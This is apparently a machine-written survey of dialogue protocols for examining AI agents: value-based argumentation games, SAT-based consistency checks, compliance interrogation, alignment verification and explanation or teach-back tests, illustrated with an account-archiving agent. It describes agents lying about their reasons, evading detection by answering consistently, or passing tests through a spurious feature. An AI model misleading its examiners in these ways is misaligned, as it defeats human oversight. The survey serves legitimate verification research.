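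To find such questions, Bench-Capon and colleagues look for arguments that are objectively acceptable but cannot be defended if values are ignored. Argument y qualifies because, without values, the three arguments defeat each other in a circle and the only admissible set is empty. If an argument can be defended without values, asking about it lets the respondent avoid appealing to them. In their own seven-argument example, only one argument is worth challenging on this basis.

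An agent can still lie about its reasons, but its ranking is now on record, so the examiner can apply that ranking to a new case and ask whether the agent accepts the result.

### Turning the examination into a formula

A small table can hold three arguments, but a realistic dispute may have dozens, so Dunne and colleagues propose translating the framework into a propositional formula, which combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". The formula has a variable for each argument, true if the respondent accepts it, and a variable for each ordered pair of values, true if the respondent prefers the first to the second. The formula is true exactly when the accepted arguments form an admissible set under a proper ranking. Its length is of the order of |A| + k³, where |A| is the number of attacks and k the number of values. The k³ term comes from checking every three values for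 circular preferences.

Each of the respondent's replies fixes one variable. If no setting of the remaining variables makes the formula true, the replies are inconsistent and the examiner can play RESOLVE. If every setting that makes the formula true gives the same answer for an argument the respondent would not comment on, the examiner can play FOUND.

The translation needs a small fix to handle denials. The empty set is always admissible, so an agent that denied all three arguments about Hal would satisfy the formula, even though it should lose for denying y. To prevent this, the formula can also require that the ranking is complete and that every denied argument is defeated by an accepted one. Dunne and Bench-Capon note that the preferred extension always meets this second requirement when the ranking is complete.

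For Hal's case, let a stand for "property ranks above life". The repaired formula then amounts to three conditions, where ↔ means "if and only if", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and":

- x ↔ ¬z
- y ↔ ¬(x ∧ a)
- z ↔ ¬(y ∧ ¬a)

Each condition makes an argument acceptable exactly when no accepted argument defeats it. Suppose the agent denies y. Then, by the second condition, x and a must both be true. Since a is true, the third condition makes z true. But the first condition then makes x false, which is a contradiction.

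Programs called SAT solvers do this kind of reasoning automatically, and an examiner could also use one to choose her next question. For each argument she has not yet asked about, the solver can check whether acceptance and denial would both fit the earlier replies. If only one would fit, the question may expose an inconsistency, and if both would, an honest answer will narrow down the agent's ranking. Dunne and colleagues only outlined their approach and left experiments for later, but they expected that an examiner with a limited number of questions would have to choose each one based on the replies so far.

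### How hard the calculation is

A respondent with something to hide needs to know when it can safely decline to comment, but Dunne and colleagues point out that deciding whether NO-COMMENT(p) loses is coNP-complete. The examiner must solve much the same problem before she can play FOUND.

A yes-or-no problem is in coNP if a "no" answer can always be confirmed quickly given the right evidence. For example, if the question is whether p is acceptable under every ranking, a single ranking under which p is not acceptable proves that the answer is "no". There may be no such shortcut for "yes", and the number of rankings grows quickly with the number of values. Ten values can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and twenty in about 2.4 quintillion. The problem is coNP-complete, which means that every other problem in coNP can be translated efficiently into it. A method that solved it quickly for every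 framework would therefore solve all of them quickly.

Dunne and Bench-Capon proved the underlying result by translating from 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "u or v or not w", and the problem is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The translation works as follows:

1. Each variable becomes a circle of four arguments with two values that alternate, one for "true" and one for "false". Ranking the first value above the second corresponds to making the variable true.
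2. Each clause becomes an argument. It is attacked by arguments from the circles of its three variables, and an attack can succeed only if the ranking gives that variable the setting the clause asks for.
3. All the clauses attack one further argument, which represents the whole formula. This argument is acceptable under some ranking exactly when the formula can be made true.
4. The argument for the whole formula attacks a last argument, called "test". Test is acceptable under every ranking exactly when the formula cannot be made true.

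Anyone with a quick general method for deciding whether test is objectively acceptable could therefore decide 3-SAT quickly as well.

This result concerns the worst case, and it does not prove that the calculation needs exponential time. Researchers had long commonly assumed that 3-SAT does, but this assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was shown to be false in October 2026, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The new algorithm, which OpenAI published, is faster than exponential but still not polynomial, so it leaves open whether P equals NP, as the Czech site Root.cz points out in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. If P does equal NP, the examiner's problem can also be solved in polynomial time.

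The problem is easier for some kinds of framework. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, showed that it can be solved in polynomial time if no more than two arguments share a value and the arguments divide into two groups with no attacks within either group. With only the first condition, the problem stays hard. They also found linear-time algorithms for frameworks that remain close to a tree in shape when arguments with the same value are linked. These results matter little for a short examination, because five values have only 120 rankings and a computer can try them all.

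### Investigator and suspect

An agent can answer consistently and still breach a policy. If a hospital's rules put life above property, an agent that puts property above life could pass every test for inconsistency. To find the breach, someone has to compare the agent's answers with the rules.

Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves (2021), in *Interrogating the Black Box*, designed a dialogue for this purpose between two programs, an investigator and a suspect. The system under test may be unable to hold a conversation, so the suspect is a layer of software around it that runs it on chosen inputs and describes the results in the policy's vocabulary. Unlike the respondent in Dunne and colleagues' game, the suspect cannot lie or decline to comment.

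One example is a program that takes a user and a film and suggests ten other films. Its training data contain few independently produced action films directed by women, which could make its recommendations for such films worse. The policy therefore requires that the ten suggestions for any such film together cover at least ten genres.

The investigator opens each dialogue with a topic, which consists of a set of inputs and a set of output labels. One topic covers films directed by women, with the labels "high variety", "medium variety" and "low variety". There are seven topics, one for each of the three features in the policy, one for each pair of features, and one for all three together. The suspect replies with a series of arguments, each consisting of an input and the label for its output. When it has no more arguments, both programs close the dialogue.

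Two of these arguments attack each other if their inputs are similar but their labels differ. Aler Tubella and colleagues counted inputs as similar if they had the same user and films with similar keywords. In the archiving job, the arguments for two accounts would attack each other if the accounts had the same login and payment history but the agent archived one and kept the other.

The investigator then applies an acceptance protocol to the graph. It first computes the graph's extensions under the tester's choice of Dung's definitions. It accepts a topic sceptically if every extension contains all the topic's labels, and credulously if each label occurs in at least one extension. Otherwise it rejects the topic. If it accepts all the topics sceptically and their labels are consistent with the policy, it "strongly believes" the suspect. If it accepts them only credulously, it "credulously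 believes" the suspect. The tester decides which level of belief is sufficient.

In a small trial, the topic of films directed by women produced ten arguments, only three of which were in the grounded extension. The arguments also had four stable extensions, which are conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them. One of the arguments for high variety appeared in only one of the four, which Aler Tubella and colleagues interpret as low evidence for it. They did not give a final verdict on whether the recommender complied.

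The trial shows how the method finds similar inputs with different results, but its measure of consistency has a weakness. All attacks here are mutual, so the grounded extension contains exactly the arguments that nothing attacks. A film with no similar films in the sample is always included, even if the system would have given a similar film a different result.

The acceptance rule also works badly with these topics. If a recommender always produced high variety, the labels "medium" and "low" would never occur, so the investigator would reject the topic even though the system had complied perfectly. Removing these two labels would not help, because the suspect reports only results that match the topic's labels and would then leave out every failure. It would be better to collect all three labels and then check whether the label is "high variety" for each input that the policy covers.

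A list with exactly ten genres satisfies the policy, but the suspect in the example uses "high variety" only for more than ten. It would describe that list as "medium", and the label would make a compliant result look like a breach.

Aler Tubella and colleagues chose not to measure compliance as a percentage. The user with the archiving job would probably want a percentage as well, since locking out one paying customer in ten thousand is very different from locking out one in four. The graph would help her mainly by showing pairs of similar accounts that the agent treated differently, which she could then ask it to explain. The method's designers acknowledge that it only works with inputs that match the policy and outputs that can be described in the policy's terms.

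### Checking a transcript for contradictions

Nieves, with Brännström and Guerrero, later proposed a similar check for agents that run on language models in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (2026). They argue that such agents are "erratic" because the agents make things up and contradict themselves. A second program, the verification agent, would test what an agent says by questioning it directly or by following its conversation with a person without taking part.

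The verification agent works with three sets of logical statements:

- Σ_P contains the rules of the dialogue protocol.
- Σ_D contains what the agent has asserted in the dialogue.
- Σ_V contains the properties that the agent's behaviour should have, such as compliance with a policy.

The agent passes if the three sets together do not lead to a contradiction, which Nieves and colleagues write as Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥. If they do lead to one, the agent may have broken the protocol, for example by leaving the topic, or it may have made assertions that are incompatible with each other or breach the required properties. It is also possible that the agent did nothing wrong and someone specified the properties badly.

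In an example from Nieves and colleagues, the agent asserts that q follows from p and then that r follows from q. Σ_D therefore contains two rules, p ⇒ q and q ⇒ r. Together they make r follow from p, which the policy forbids, so verification fails.

Whether it does fail depends on how the policy is written down. In the archiving job, the letters could have these meanings for account B, the one with a recent payment but no recent login:

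- p: nobody has logged in to account B for a year.
- q: account B is inactive.
- r: the agent should archive account B.

The agent has asserted that the account is inactive because nobody has logged in, and that it should archive the account because the account is inactive. Under the company's policy, a year without logins is not enough to justify archiving an account.

A programmer might encode this policy as "if p, then not r". In ordinary logic, this does not contradict the agent's two rules, because all three statements are true if p is false. The verification agent would therefore find no breach and could only infer that somebody has logged in to account B. Applied to all accounts, this version would also be too strict, since it would forbid archiving account A, which really is inactive.

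The contradiction appears if the programmer encodes the policy as "p and not r". From p and the agent's first rule, the verification agent derives q. From q and the second rule, it derives r, which contradicts "not r". This encoding works because it describes an actual case, an account that has no logins and must stay open. Another solution is to add p to the agent's assertions and check whether r follows.

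Nieves and colleagues propose this check but report no experiments. To apply it, someone must first translate the agent's ordinary sentences into logical rules, which they list among the open problems. The check also covers only what the agent asserted in one conversation. Formal verification of conventional software aims to cover everything a program could do, and Nieves and colleagues hope that future tools will similarly explore the possible continuations of a dialogue. Until then, an agent whose transcript contains no contradictions could still breach policy in its next conversation.

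### When a few questions are enough

Under strong assumptions, a short list of questions can certify an agent for all the cases it will meet. Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare such a list to a driving test. They assume that the agent is rational, meaning it always chooses the option with the highest score under a fixed reward function. They also assume that the agent and the human both calculate scores as a weighted sum of the same known features, though possibly with different weights. Their first theorem shows that a tester can then efficiently verify whether the agent's choices are always best by the human's standards, provided the tester can ask about the agent's weights, its scores or its preferences between courses of action.

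A simplified version of the archiving job illustrates the idea. Suppose that nobody has logged in to any of the accounts on the list for a year, and that the agent considers only two features. Archiving an account frees storage, which has weight s, and may lock out paying customers, each of whom has weight c. Keeping an account scores zero. The user's two test accounts then give two conditions:

- The agent should archive account A, which has no paying customer, so s > 0.
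- The agent should keep account B, which has one paying customer, so s + c < 0.

The user does not need to ask about accounts that two or more paying customers share. With two customers, the condition is s + 2c < 0, which follows from the other two conditions because they make c negative. The same reasoning applies to any larger number. If the agent truthfully says that it strictly prefers archiving A and strictly prefers keeping B, these two answers are enough to verify its preferences for the entire list, however long it is.

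Watching what the agent does with A and B would not be enough. If it keeps account B, the user knows only that s + c is not above zero. The sum could be exactly zero, in which case the agent is indifferent and might archive the next paying customer. Brown and colleagues also developed approximate tests and tried them in a driving simulation and in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments made of squares. They also proved that two questions can be enough to verify an agent across infinitely many environments, if the tester can design the test situations freely. Panigrahi and Patnaik, in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, later extended the gridworld tests to rewards that are not weighted sums and to a larger set of actions.

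The assumption about shared features is the hardest to satisfy with a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the features that affect its decisions. Suppose the agent ignores payments and keeps only accounts with a "premium" tag, and account B happens to have one. The agent would sincerely prefer archiving A and keeping B, so it would pass the test and then lock out every paying customer without the tag.

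## Testing understanding through explanation

An agent that relies on the "premium" tag can sort accounts A and B correctly, but it would struggle to explain why the company archives one and keeps the other. An examiner can therefore learn something by asking for an explanation. Most researchers who have written rules for explanation dialogues were thinking of a program explaining something to a person. Their work still helps with examining an agent, because they had to decide how to tell whether an explanation has succeeded.

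### Explanation as a transfer of understanding

In *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, Walton (2004) defined a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding from one party in a dialogue to the other. An explanation helps someone make sense of a statement they already accept, whereas an argument gives them a reason to accept one they doubt. Nobody doubts that cows can digest grass, so a speaker who mentions the enzymes in a cow's gut is explaining that fact, not arguing for it.

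A "why" question can request an explanation or challenge a statement. An agent that asks why account B should stay open may doubt that it should, or may accept that it should and want to know the reason. *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011) uses the parties' commitments to distinguish the two requests. A party may ask for an explanation of a statement only if both parties are committed to it, and may challenge a statement only if the other party alone is committed to it. When the commitments don't show which request was meant, someone has to ask the questioner.

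Even a request for an explanation that seems clear can be ambiguous. Walton's example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?", whose meaning depends on whether the speaker stresses "Adam", "eat" or "apple". Similarly, an examiner who asks "Why did you archive account A?" may want to know why the agent chose A over B, or why it archived the account instead of deleting it. If she doesn't say which she means, the agent may give a good answer to a question she didn't intend to ask.

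The two parties also need some common ground. In one of Walton's examples, Arlene explains the office photocopier to Bob, who has used other photocopiers but not this one. She doesn't have to explain photocopying, only how this machine differs from others. An agent already knows what logins and payments are, so the user only has to explain what her company means by "inactive".

Bob may believe that he has followed Arlene's explanation and still be unable to make a two-sided copy. Walton warned that a person's confidence in having understood can be highly misleading, so a dialogue system needs some better evidence than the listener's word. His own system, called CE, dates from 2007. It has two parties, an explainer and an explainee, and works as follows:

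1. The explainer asserts a statement that both parties accept as true.
2. The explainee asks for an explanation of it.
3. The explainer offers one or admits to having none.
4. The explainee asks for further explanation or says that they understand.

*A dialogue system specification for explanation* (Walton, 2011) added a test of whether the listener has understood the explanation. The parties shift to an examination dialogue, which has its own rules. In the archiving case, the user would stop explaining the policy and start asking the agent about particular accounts.

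Bex and Walton also combine explanation with examination, but they use examination to test the explanation. The explainee asks a why-question, hears the explainer's story and asks about anything odd in it. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they examine the explainer until the story either withstands the questions or fails. This would suit a user who doubts the agent's account of why four hundred paying customers lost access, but it would not show whether she had understood that account.

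### A list of what is not yet understood

CE keeps no record of what the explainee has understood so far. Arioua and Croitoru added such a record and rebuilt the system on Prakken's framework so that the parties can return to earlier points in the dialogue. In the table, p and q are statements and S is the set of statements that explains p.

| Move | Who makes it | Meaning | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
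| ASSERT(p) | explainer | p is a fact that both parties accept | EXPLAIN(p) |
| EXPLAIN(p) | explainee | please explain p | ATTEMPT(S, p) or INABILITY(p) |
| ATTEMPT(S, p) | explainer | S explains p | POSITIVE(p), NEGATIVE(q, p) for some q in S, or NEGATIVE(S, p) |
| INABILITY(p) | explainer | I have no explanation of p | none |
| POSITIVE(p) | explainee | I understand the explanation of p | none |
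| NEGATIVE(q, p) | explainee | I don't understand q in the explanation of p | EXPLAIN(q), also from the explainee |
| NEGATIVE(S, p) | explainee | I don't understand the explanation as a whole | none |

The explainer has an ordinary commitment store. The explainee has a store of statements they do not yet understand. EXPLAIN(p) adds p to this store, and POSITIVE(p) removes p.

Suppose the user explains to the agent why account B should stay open. The example uses these abbreviations:

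- *keep B*: account B should stay open
- *paid*: the owner of account B paid last month
- *rule*: any payment in the last twelve months keeps an account active
- *lockout*: archiving an account locks its owner out, and paying customers need access

| Step | Move | Not yet understood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asserts *keep B*. | empty |
| 2 | The agent asks for an explanation of *keep B*. | keep B |
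| 3 | The user explains *keep B* by *paid* and *rule*. | keep B |
| 4 | The agent replies that it doesn't understand *rule* and asks for an explanation. | keep B, rule |
| 5 | The user explains *rule* by *lockout*. | keep B, rule |
| 6 | The agent replies that it understands *rule*. | keep B |
| 7 | The agent replies that it understands *keep B*. | empty |

The store also prevents circular explanations, because the explainer may not use any statement currently in it. In step 5, the user could not explain the rule by saying that accounts such as B should stay open, because that is what the agent first wanted her to explain. Without this ban, the two parties could repeat the same circular explanation forever.

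The ban is a problem when the process being explained is circular. Bex and Walton describe a diabetic who produces more insulin as he gains weight, eats more because of the insulin, and gains more weight as a result. Someone who wants to understand this needs to hear the whole loop. Under Arioua and Croitoru's rule, an explainee who began by asking about the weight gain could never hear the last step, since it mentions the weight gain again.

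Arioua and Croitoru prove that the dialogue always ends if every statement has a finite number of explanations and every explanation is finite. If each statement has k explanations, each made up of k statements, and the longest chain of explanations has length D, they estimate the maximum number of moves to be on the order of k^D. This seems too low, because an explainee who understands nothing can ask about all k statements in all k explanations. Each level of the dialogue can therefore multiply the number of requests by k², which leads to k^(2D). For k = 3 and D = 3, the first formula gives 27 and the second 729, so a dialogue that is guaranteed to end may still take too long for a user with a deadline.

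### When the store is empty

Arioua and Croitoru count a dialogue as successful if the store is empty at the end. They admit that this cannot establish whether the explainee has really understood, and they mention Walton's examination as an alternative.

The archiving example shows why the admission matters. Suppose that after step 7 the agent comes to account D. Its owner last logged in two years ago, and the only transaction since then is a refund from the company. The agent keeps the account open because of "last spring's payment". It had not grasped that the customer must make the payment, although it had declared that it understood the rule and the store was empty.

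Under another of Arioua and Croitoru's rules, an explainee (here, the agent) who has said that they understand an explanation may not reply later that they don't. The rule assumes that the explainee is prudent and claims to understand only when sure of it. Arioua and Croitoru acknowledge that a person may have an illusion of understanding and should get a second chance, but they leave this case out for simplicity.

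An examiner cannot leave out the illusion of understanding, because she is looking for agents that have it. Such an agent has no reason to hold back its declaration that it understands, and being sure doesn't help if it is wrong. It would be better for the examiner to control the store. When the agent gets a new case wrong, she puts the misunderstood statement back, whatever the agent has declared. The proof that the dialogue ends relies on the ban on revoking, so she would need another limit. A finite list of test cases would do, provided that each case can reopen a statement only once.

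A statement in an attempted explanation can also leave the store of things not understood if the parties then shift to a persuasion dialogue about it and the explainer wins. But this mixes up the two purposes that Walton separated. An agent might concede that any payment keeps an account active, and so lose the argument, without knowing what counts as a payment.

### One protocol instead of several

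A system that shifts between explanation, persuasion and examination needs rules about when to shift and what happens to the stores. *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2025) avoids this extra layer of rules by combining elements of persuasion, information-seeking and query dialogues in a single protocol, called EQR.

The explainer begins by stating an explanation. The explainee must then ask about it or deny it, because accepting it at once would make the dialogue pointless. The parties then take turns to state, ask or deny things, and they concede or reject what the other has said. The explainer wins if the explainee concedes and leaves, and loses by conceding and leaving first. If either party leaves after rejecting the other's last point, the dialogue is a draw.

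In an example from Castagna and colleagues, the explainer says that it will rain soon because it is windy and dark clouds are coming. The explainee asks how that can be when it is sunny and not very windy. The explainer cites the forecast on Channel 717. The explainee answers that the channel is very unreliable, especially about the weather, and wins if the explainer accepts this.

Castagna and colleagues prove that the explainer can win or draw exactly when the explanation belongs to an admissible set in Dung's sense. Winning therefore shows that the explanation can be defended against every attack. They also hold that winning shows a transfer of understanding, but their reasoning here is weaker because they assume that both parties agreed beforehand on the facts, the language and the logic, and so share a common understanding of the topic. A user and an agent can agree on the wording of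 a policy and still apply it differently, as they did with the refund.

Walton's separate examination would reveal this difference, but EQR omits that examination for simplicity. Castagna and colleagues compare EQR with education dialogues, in which a tutor quizzes a learner on questions the tutor can already answer, and note that EQR has no such quiz. They tested the protocol only on paper and left user studies for later.

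### The study with Roomie

In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024) describe DR-Arg, a framework in which an AI agent explains its decisions to a person. They tested the system on people. The person can query a decision, the agent can support it with an argument, and each can refute what the other says. The dialogue ends when the person plays a move called "understand". Vasileiou and colleagues chose this move over "agree" because a person can follow the agent's reasoning and still think it wrong. Similarly, an agent being examined may understand the archiving policy and still have good objections to it.

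The theory includes a proof that every completed dialogue is successful, but this result follows from its definition of success. The theory represents the person's knowledge as a set of logical formulas. After the dialogue, it adds the agent's arguments to this set until the decision follows from the set, and removes any formulas that contradict those arguments, so a person in the theory cannot fail to understand.

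Their measure of understanding also depends on this assumption. It compares the person's set of formulas, K_E, with the agent's set, K_R:

Σ = a · 2|K_E ∩ K_R| / (|K_E| + |K_R|) + (1 − a) · 2|B_E ∩ B_R| / (|B_E| + |B_R|)

B_E and B_R contain the basic facts that follow from each set, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The similarity is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. In a small worked example with a = 0.5 and an ideal listener who absorbs everything, a dialogue raises the similarity to 0.90, while a single explanation raises it only to 0.50.

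For the experiment, Vasileiou and colleagues invented a household robot called Roomie. Participants read that they had just unpacked the robot and that it would not connect to the internet, although the app showed it as "connected", the cable was secure and a light was flashing next to the internet port. All of them first asked Roomie why it was disconnected. One group then received a single explanation, which a program had computed by assuming they knew the information in the introduction. The other group could choose follow-up questions from a set of four and stop whenever they liked.

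Afterwards, everyone answered four multiple-choice questions with four options each. They had to identify why Roomie had no connection (a hardware lock), why there were problems although the owner had paid for the full package (an expired licence), why the light was flashing (a low battery) and why the app showed a connection (it was out of date). They also rated their satisfaction. Of the 100 people recruited, 97 finished.

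| Group | People | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all participants | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, stopped after one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, asked more than one question | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The difference between the two main groups was statistically significant, but its size is hard to interpret. Someone who guessed at random would score 1.0 on average, so the people who got a single explanation did much worse than chance. The introduction may have misled them by presenting the flashing light as a sign that the port was in use, which was one of the wrong answers to the question about the light. The dialogue group could also get more information from Roomie, so it is unclear how much of its advantage came from asking questions and how much from being told more.

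The two subgroups are even less comparable, because participants sorted themselves into them. People who were more interested or careful probably asked more questions and might have scored higher anyway. All participants had at least an undergraduate education, and the test covered only facts of the case they had just discussed.

The study measured how well people understood the agent, not whether the agent understood anything. Roomie could have given the same scripted answers without understanding them.

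### Teach-back

To test an agent's understanding of a task, the user can explain the task, then ask the agent to explain it back and apply it to a case she has not mentioned. The idea comes from Gordon Pask, a British cybernetics researcher who developed a theory of learning as conversation in the 1970s. In his theory, learners show that they understand a topic by teaching it back to the teacher. They have to explain both how something works and why, and reciting the teacher's words is not enough. In a series of experiments, Pask and Bernard Scott had students learn a classification of imaginary Martian animals and then teach it back. Because the animals were invented, the students could not rely on prior knowledge.

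Doctors and nurses now use teach-back with patients, for example by asking them to describe in their own words how they will take a new medicine. A patient who can do this has at least remembered the instructions. An agent's answer may not show even that, because the user's explanation is usually still in the text that the language model is working from, and the model can easily rephrase it. Walton cites the philosopher R. G. Collingwood's point that merely repeating someone else's thoughts does not amount to understanding them, and a fluent paraphrase may be little more than repetition. The test therefore has to rely mostly on the new cases, and this still leaves open how much even a complete teach-back proves.

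For the archiving job, the user first tells the agent that an account is inactive if its owner has neither logged in nor paid anything for twelve months, and that archiving locks the owner out. She has prepared two accounts but doesn't mention them yet:

- Account E: the owner last logged in fifteen months ago and paid for an annual subscription ten months ago.
- Account F: the owner last logged in and last paid two years ago. Last week the company tried to charge the owner's card, and the bank refused.

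She also writes down the right answers in advance, so that a plausible reply can't talk her into changing them.

| Step | What the user asks | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain back | When is an account inactive, and why do payments matter as well as logins? | The agent gives both conditions and the period, and explains that a paying customer would lose access. | It omits a condition, adds one of its own, or only rearranges her sentence. |
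| 2. Apply | What should happen to account E, and why? | It keeps the account because of the payment ten months ago. | It archives the account, or keeps it for another reason, such as a "premium" tag. |
| 3. Apply to a harder case | What should happen to account F, and why? | It archives the account because the owner has paid nothing for two years. | It keeps the account because of last week's charge. |
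| 4. Change the case | What would have to be different for account E to be inactive? | The last payment would have to be more than twelve months old. | It names a change that leaves the account active. |

An agent that passes the first step and fails the second can state the policy but not use it. One that does the reverse may have reached the right answer by a wrong rule, so the user should try more accounts before trusting it. The last step is harder to pass by luck than the second and third because the agent has to come up with the decisive fact itself instead of choosing between "archive" and "keep".

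Suppose the agent passes every step except the third, where it treats the refused charge as a payment. The user adds "what counts as a payment" to her list of things the agent has not understood. She explains that the money must actually come from the customer. The agent replies that it understands, but she leaves the entry on the list because she has just told it the answer for account F. She then asks about account G, whose owner has neither logged in nor paid for two years but received a credit from the company last month. If the agent archives it and gives the right reason, she removes the entry. The agent passes the teach-back when it has got all four steps right, on new cases where necessary, and the list is empty.

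If the agent also fails on account G, the user should not immediately conclude that it can't do the job. Clinicians treat a failed teach-back as a sign that they may have explained badly, and the user's explanation may have been unclear too. To check, she can give a colleague the same explanation and ask about the same accounts. If the colleague also keeps account F open, she needs to rewrite the instructions before testing the agent again.

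## Dialogues in which the agent asks questions and contests answers

In the teach-back, the user chose every account herself, so the test covered only the misunderstandings she had thought of. She can discover others if the agent is allowed to ask her questions and object to what she tells it.

Suppose the agent asks, before it starts the archiving job, whether a payment from a reseller counts as a payment from the customer. This suggests that it understands that payments keep an account open and has noticed a case the policy doesn't settle. If it asks whether payments matter at all, it has missed a rule it could have read. If it asks nothing, it still has to treat reseller payments one way or the other, and the user may not learn which until a customer complains.

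A good question is weak evidence of understanding on its own, because a language model can produce a sensible question about almost any instruction. The user can follow up by asking which accounts on the list depend on her answer. An agent that names the accounts that only a reseller pays for has shown what the distinction would change.

A "why" question can ask for an explanation or express doubt. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) separates these into a request for explanation and a request for justification. It also includes a request for clarification, for someone who doesn't understand a term such as "payment". If the agent has to pick one of the three, the user knows whether to supply a reason, defend her claim or define a word.

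The user can plant a mistake to test whether the agent objects when it should. She gives it a list of five accounts, says she has checked them, and asks it to prepare them for archiving. The list wrongly includes account B, whose owner paid last month. An agent that understands the policy should object to account B and mention the payment without being prompted to look at that account.

The user should also give the agent a list without mistakes, because an agent that finds fault with every list would otherwise pass. The planted mistake has to concern the policy, since spotting a misspelt name requires no knowledge of what "inactive" means. The agent must not be able to archive anything during the test. Afterwards, the user should correct the false statement or start a new conversation, because the agent may otherwise keep relying on that statement.

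### The PXP protocol

*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) introduces PXP, a protocol in which a person and a machine have the same moves and either can contest the other's answer. They discuss one case at a time. Every message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag giving the sender's response to the other's last message. In the archiving job, a prediction would be "keep account B" and an explanation would be "its owner paid last month".

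A session runs as follows:

1. One party opens with its prediction and explanation, under the tag INIT.
2. The other party compares them with its own prediction and explanation.
3. It chooses a tag from the table below and sends it with its own current prediction and explanation.
4. The parties take turns in this way until one of them ends the session.

| | The explanations agree | The explanations disagree |
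|---|---|---|
| The predictions match | RATIFY | REVISE if the sender has changed its answer, otherwise REFUTE |
| The predictions differ | REVISE if the sender has changed its answer, otherwise REFUTE | REJECT |

*Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) describes a working version of the protocol for conversations between a person and a language model. Baskar and colleagues had not built one. In this version, a party can send REJECT only after a minimum number of messages. Until then, a party that disagrees with both the prediction and the explanation sends REVISE or REFUTE.

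The tags alone determine whether a session counts as intelligible. The definitions below are those of Mestha and colleagues, and they leave the opening INIT out of account:

- A session is one-way intelligible for a party if that party sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT.
- It is two-way intelligible if it is one-way intelligible for both parties.
- It is strongly intelligible for a party if every tag that party sends is RATIFY or REVISE.
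- It is ultra-strongly intelligible for a party if it is strongly intelligible for that party and at least one of the party's tags is REVISE.

The AI researcher Donald Michie introduced the terms "strong" and "ultra-strong" in 1988. A strong machine-learning system can express what it has learned in a form people understand, and an ultra-strong one can also teach people to do better.

In the following session, the agent begins with the right answer for account B and the wrong reason:

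| Message | Sender | Tag | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent | INIT | keep account B | it has a "premium" tag |
| 2 | user | REFUTE | keep account B | its owner paid last month |
| 3 | agent | REVISE | keep account B | its owner paid last month |
| 4 | user | RATIFY | keep account B | its owner paid last month |
| 5 | agent | RATIFY | keep account B | its owner paid last month |

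This session counts as two-way intelligible, and as ultra-strongly intelligible for the agent, even though the agent only repeated the user's explanation. Every REFUTE message includes the sender's own answer, so the other party can always reach agreement by copying it.

Baskar and colleagues describe a "Compliant Machine" that revises its view to fit the human's, and they count its sessions as two-way intelligible. They also describe a "Lucky Machine" that happens to predict correctly but explains its predictions with gibberish. If this machine keeps replacing one piece of gibberish with another, it keeps sending REVISE, so the session is one-way intelligible for the machine.

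One-way intelligibility has been proved to imply some more intuitive signs of understanding, such as better performance. But the proof assumes that a party improves whenever it changes its answer to agree with the other. Under this assumption, if the user plants a mistake and the agent adopts it, the agent's error counts as an improvement.

An agent should give way when the human is right. PEIRS, a program from the early 1990s, interpreted laboratory results for pathologists. It began with about 200 rules and had 950 after about 120 working days, during which a pathologist with no programming experience corrected its conclusions. It then gave the right answer for the right reasons about 92% of the time. PEIRS had to change its rules whenever the pathologist objected, so the revisions were not evidence of understanding, but its accuracy showed that the corrections had worked.

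PXP gives too little credit for well-founded disagreement. In one of Baskar and colleagues' case studies, a radiologist assessed a program's explanations for 30 chest X-rays of possible Covid patients. Translated into PXP's tags, the assessments were 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and 2 rejections, and only the 17 ratified explanations count as intelligible to the radiologist. But in one example the radiologist objected that the explanation left out a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. Someone who could not follow the explanation would hardly have noticed the omission. Baskar and colleagues acknowledge that a REFUTE tag doesn't show whether its sender understood and disagreed or didn't understand.

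A session in which the agent correctly resists a planted mistake until the end would therefore not count as two-way intelligible. The user can avoid this by admitting the mistake once the agent has given a good reason against it. She then sends REVISE, the agent sends RATIFY, and the session meets the definition.

### X-rays and drug synthesis

Mestha and colleagues tested PXP with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on two tasks. In the first, the model diagnosed and wrote reports on 20 chest X-rays, four for each of five conditions. In the second, it proposed ways to synthesise 20 small drug molecules and explained its plans. A session could contain at most ten messages.

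In the controlled X-ray runs, a database of radiologists' diagnoses and reports took the human's place. A program checked whether the model's diagnosis matched the recorded one, and a second language model judged whether the model's report was consistent with the radiologist's. Mestha and colleagues repeated these runs five times. They managed only one controlled run for the drug task, and they describe the human's role in it as filled both by a database and by a chemist from their own team. In the uncontrolled runs, two chemists discussed the molecules with the model. Chemist 1 knew less chemistry than chemist 2 but more about computing.

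The table gives the number of sessions out of 20 that met each definition. The X-ray figures are medians of the five runs.

| | X-rays, controlled | Drugs, controlled | Drugs, chemist 1 | Drugs, chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way intelligible for the human side | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| One-way intelligible for the model | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Strongly intelligible for the human side | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
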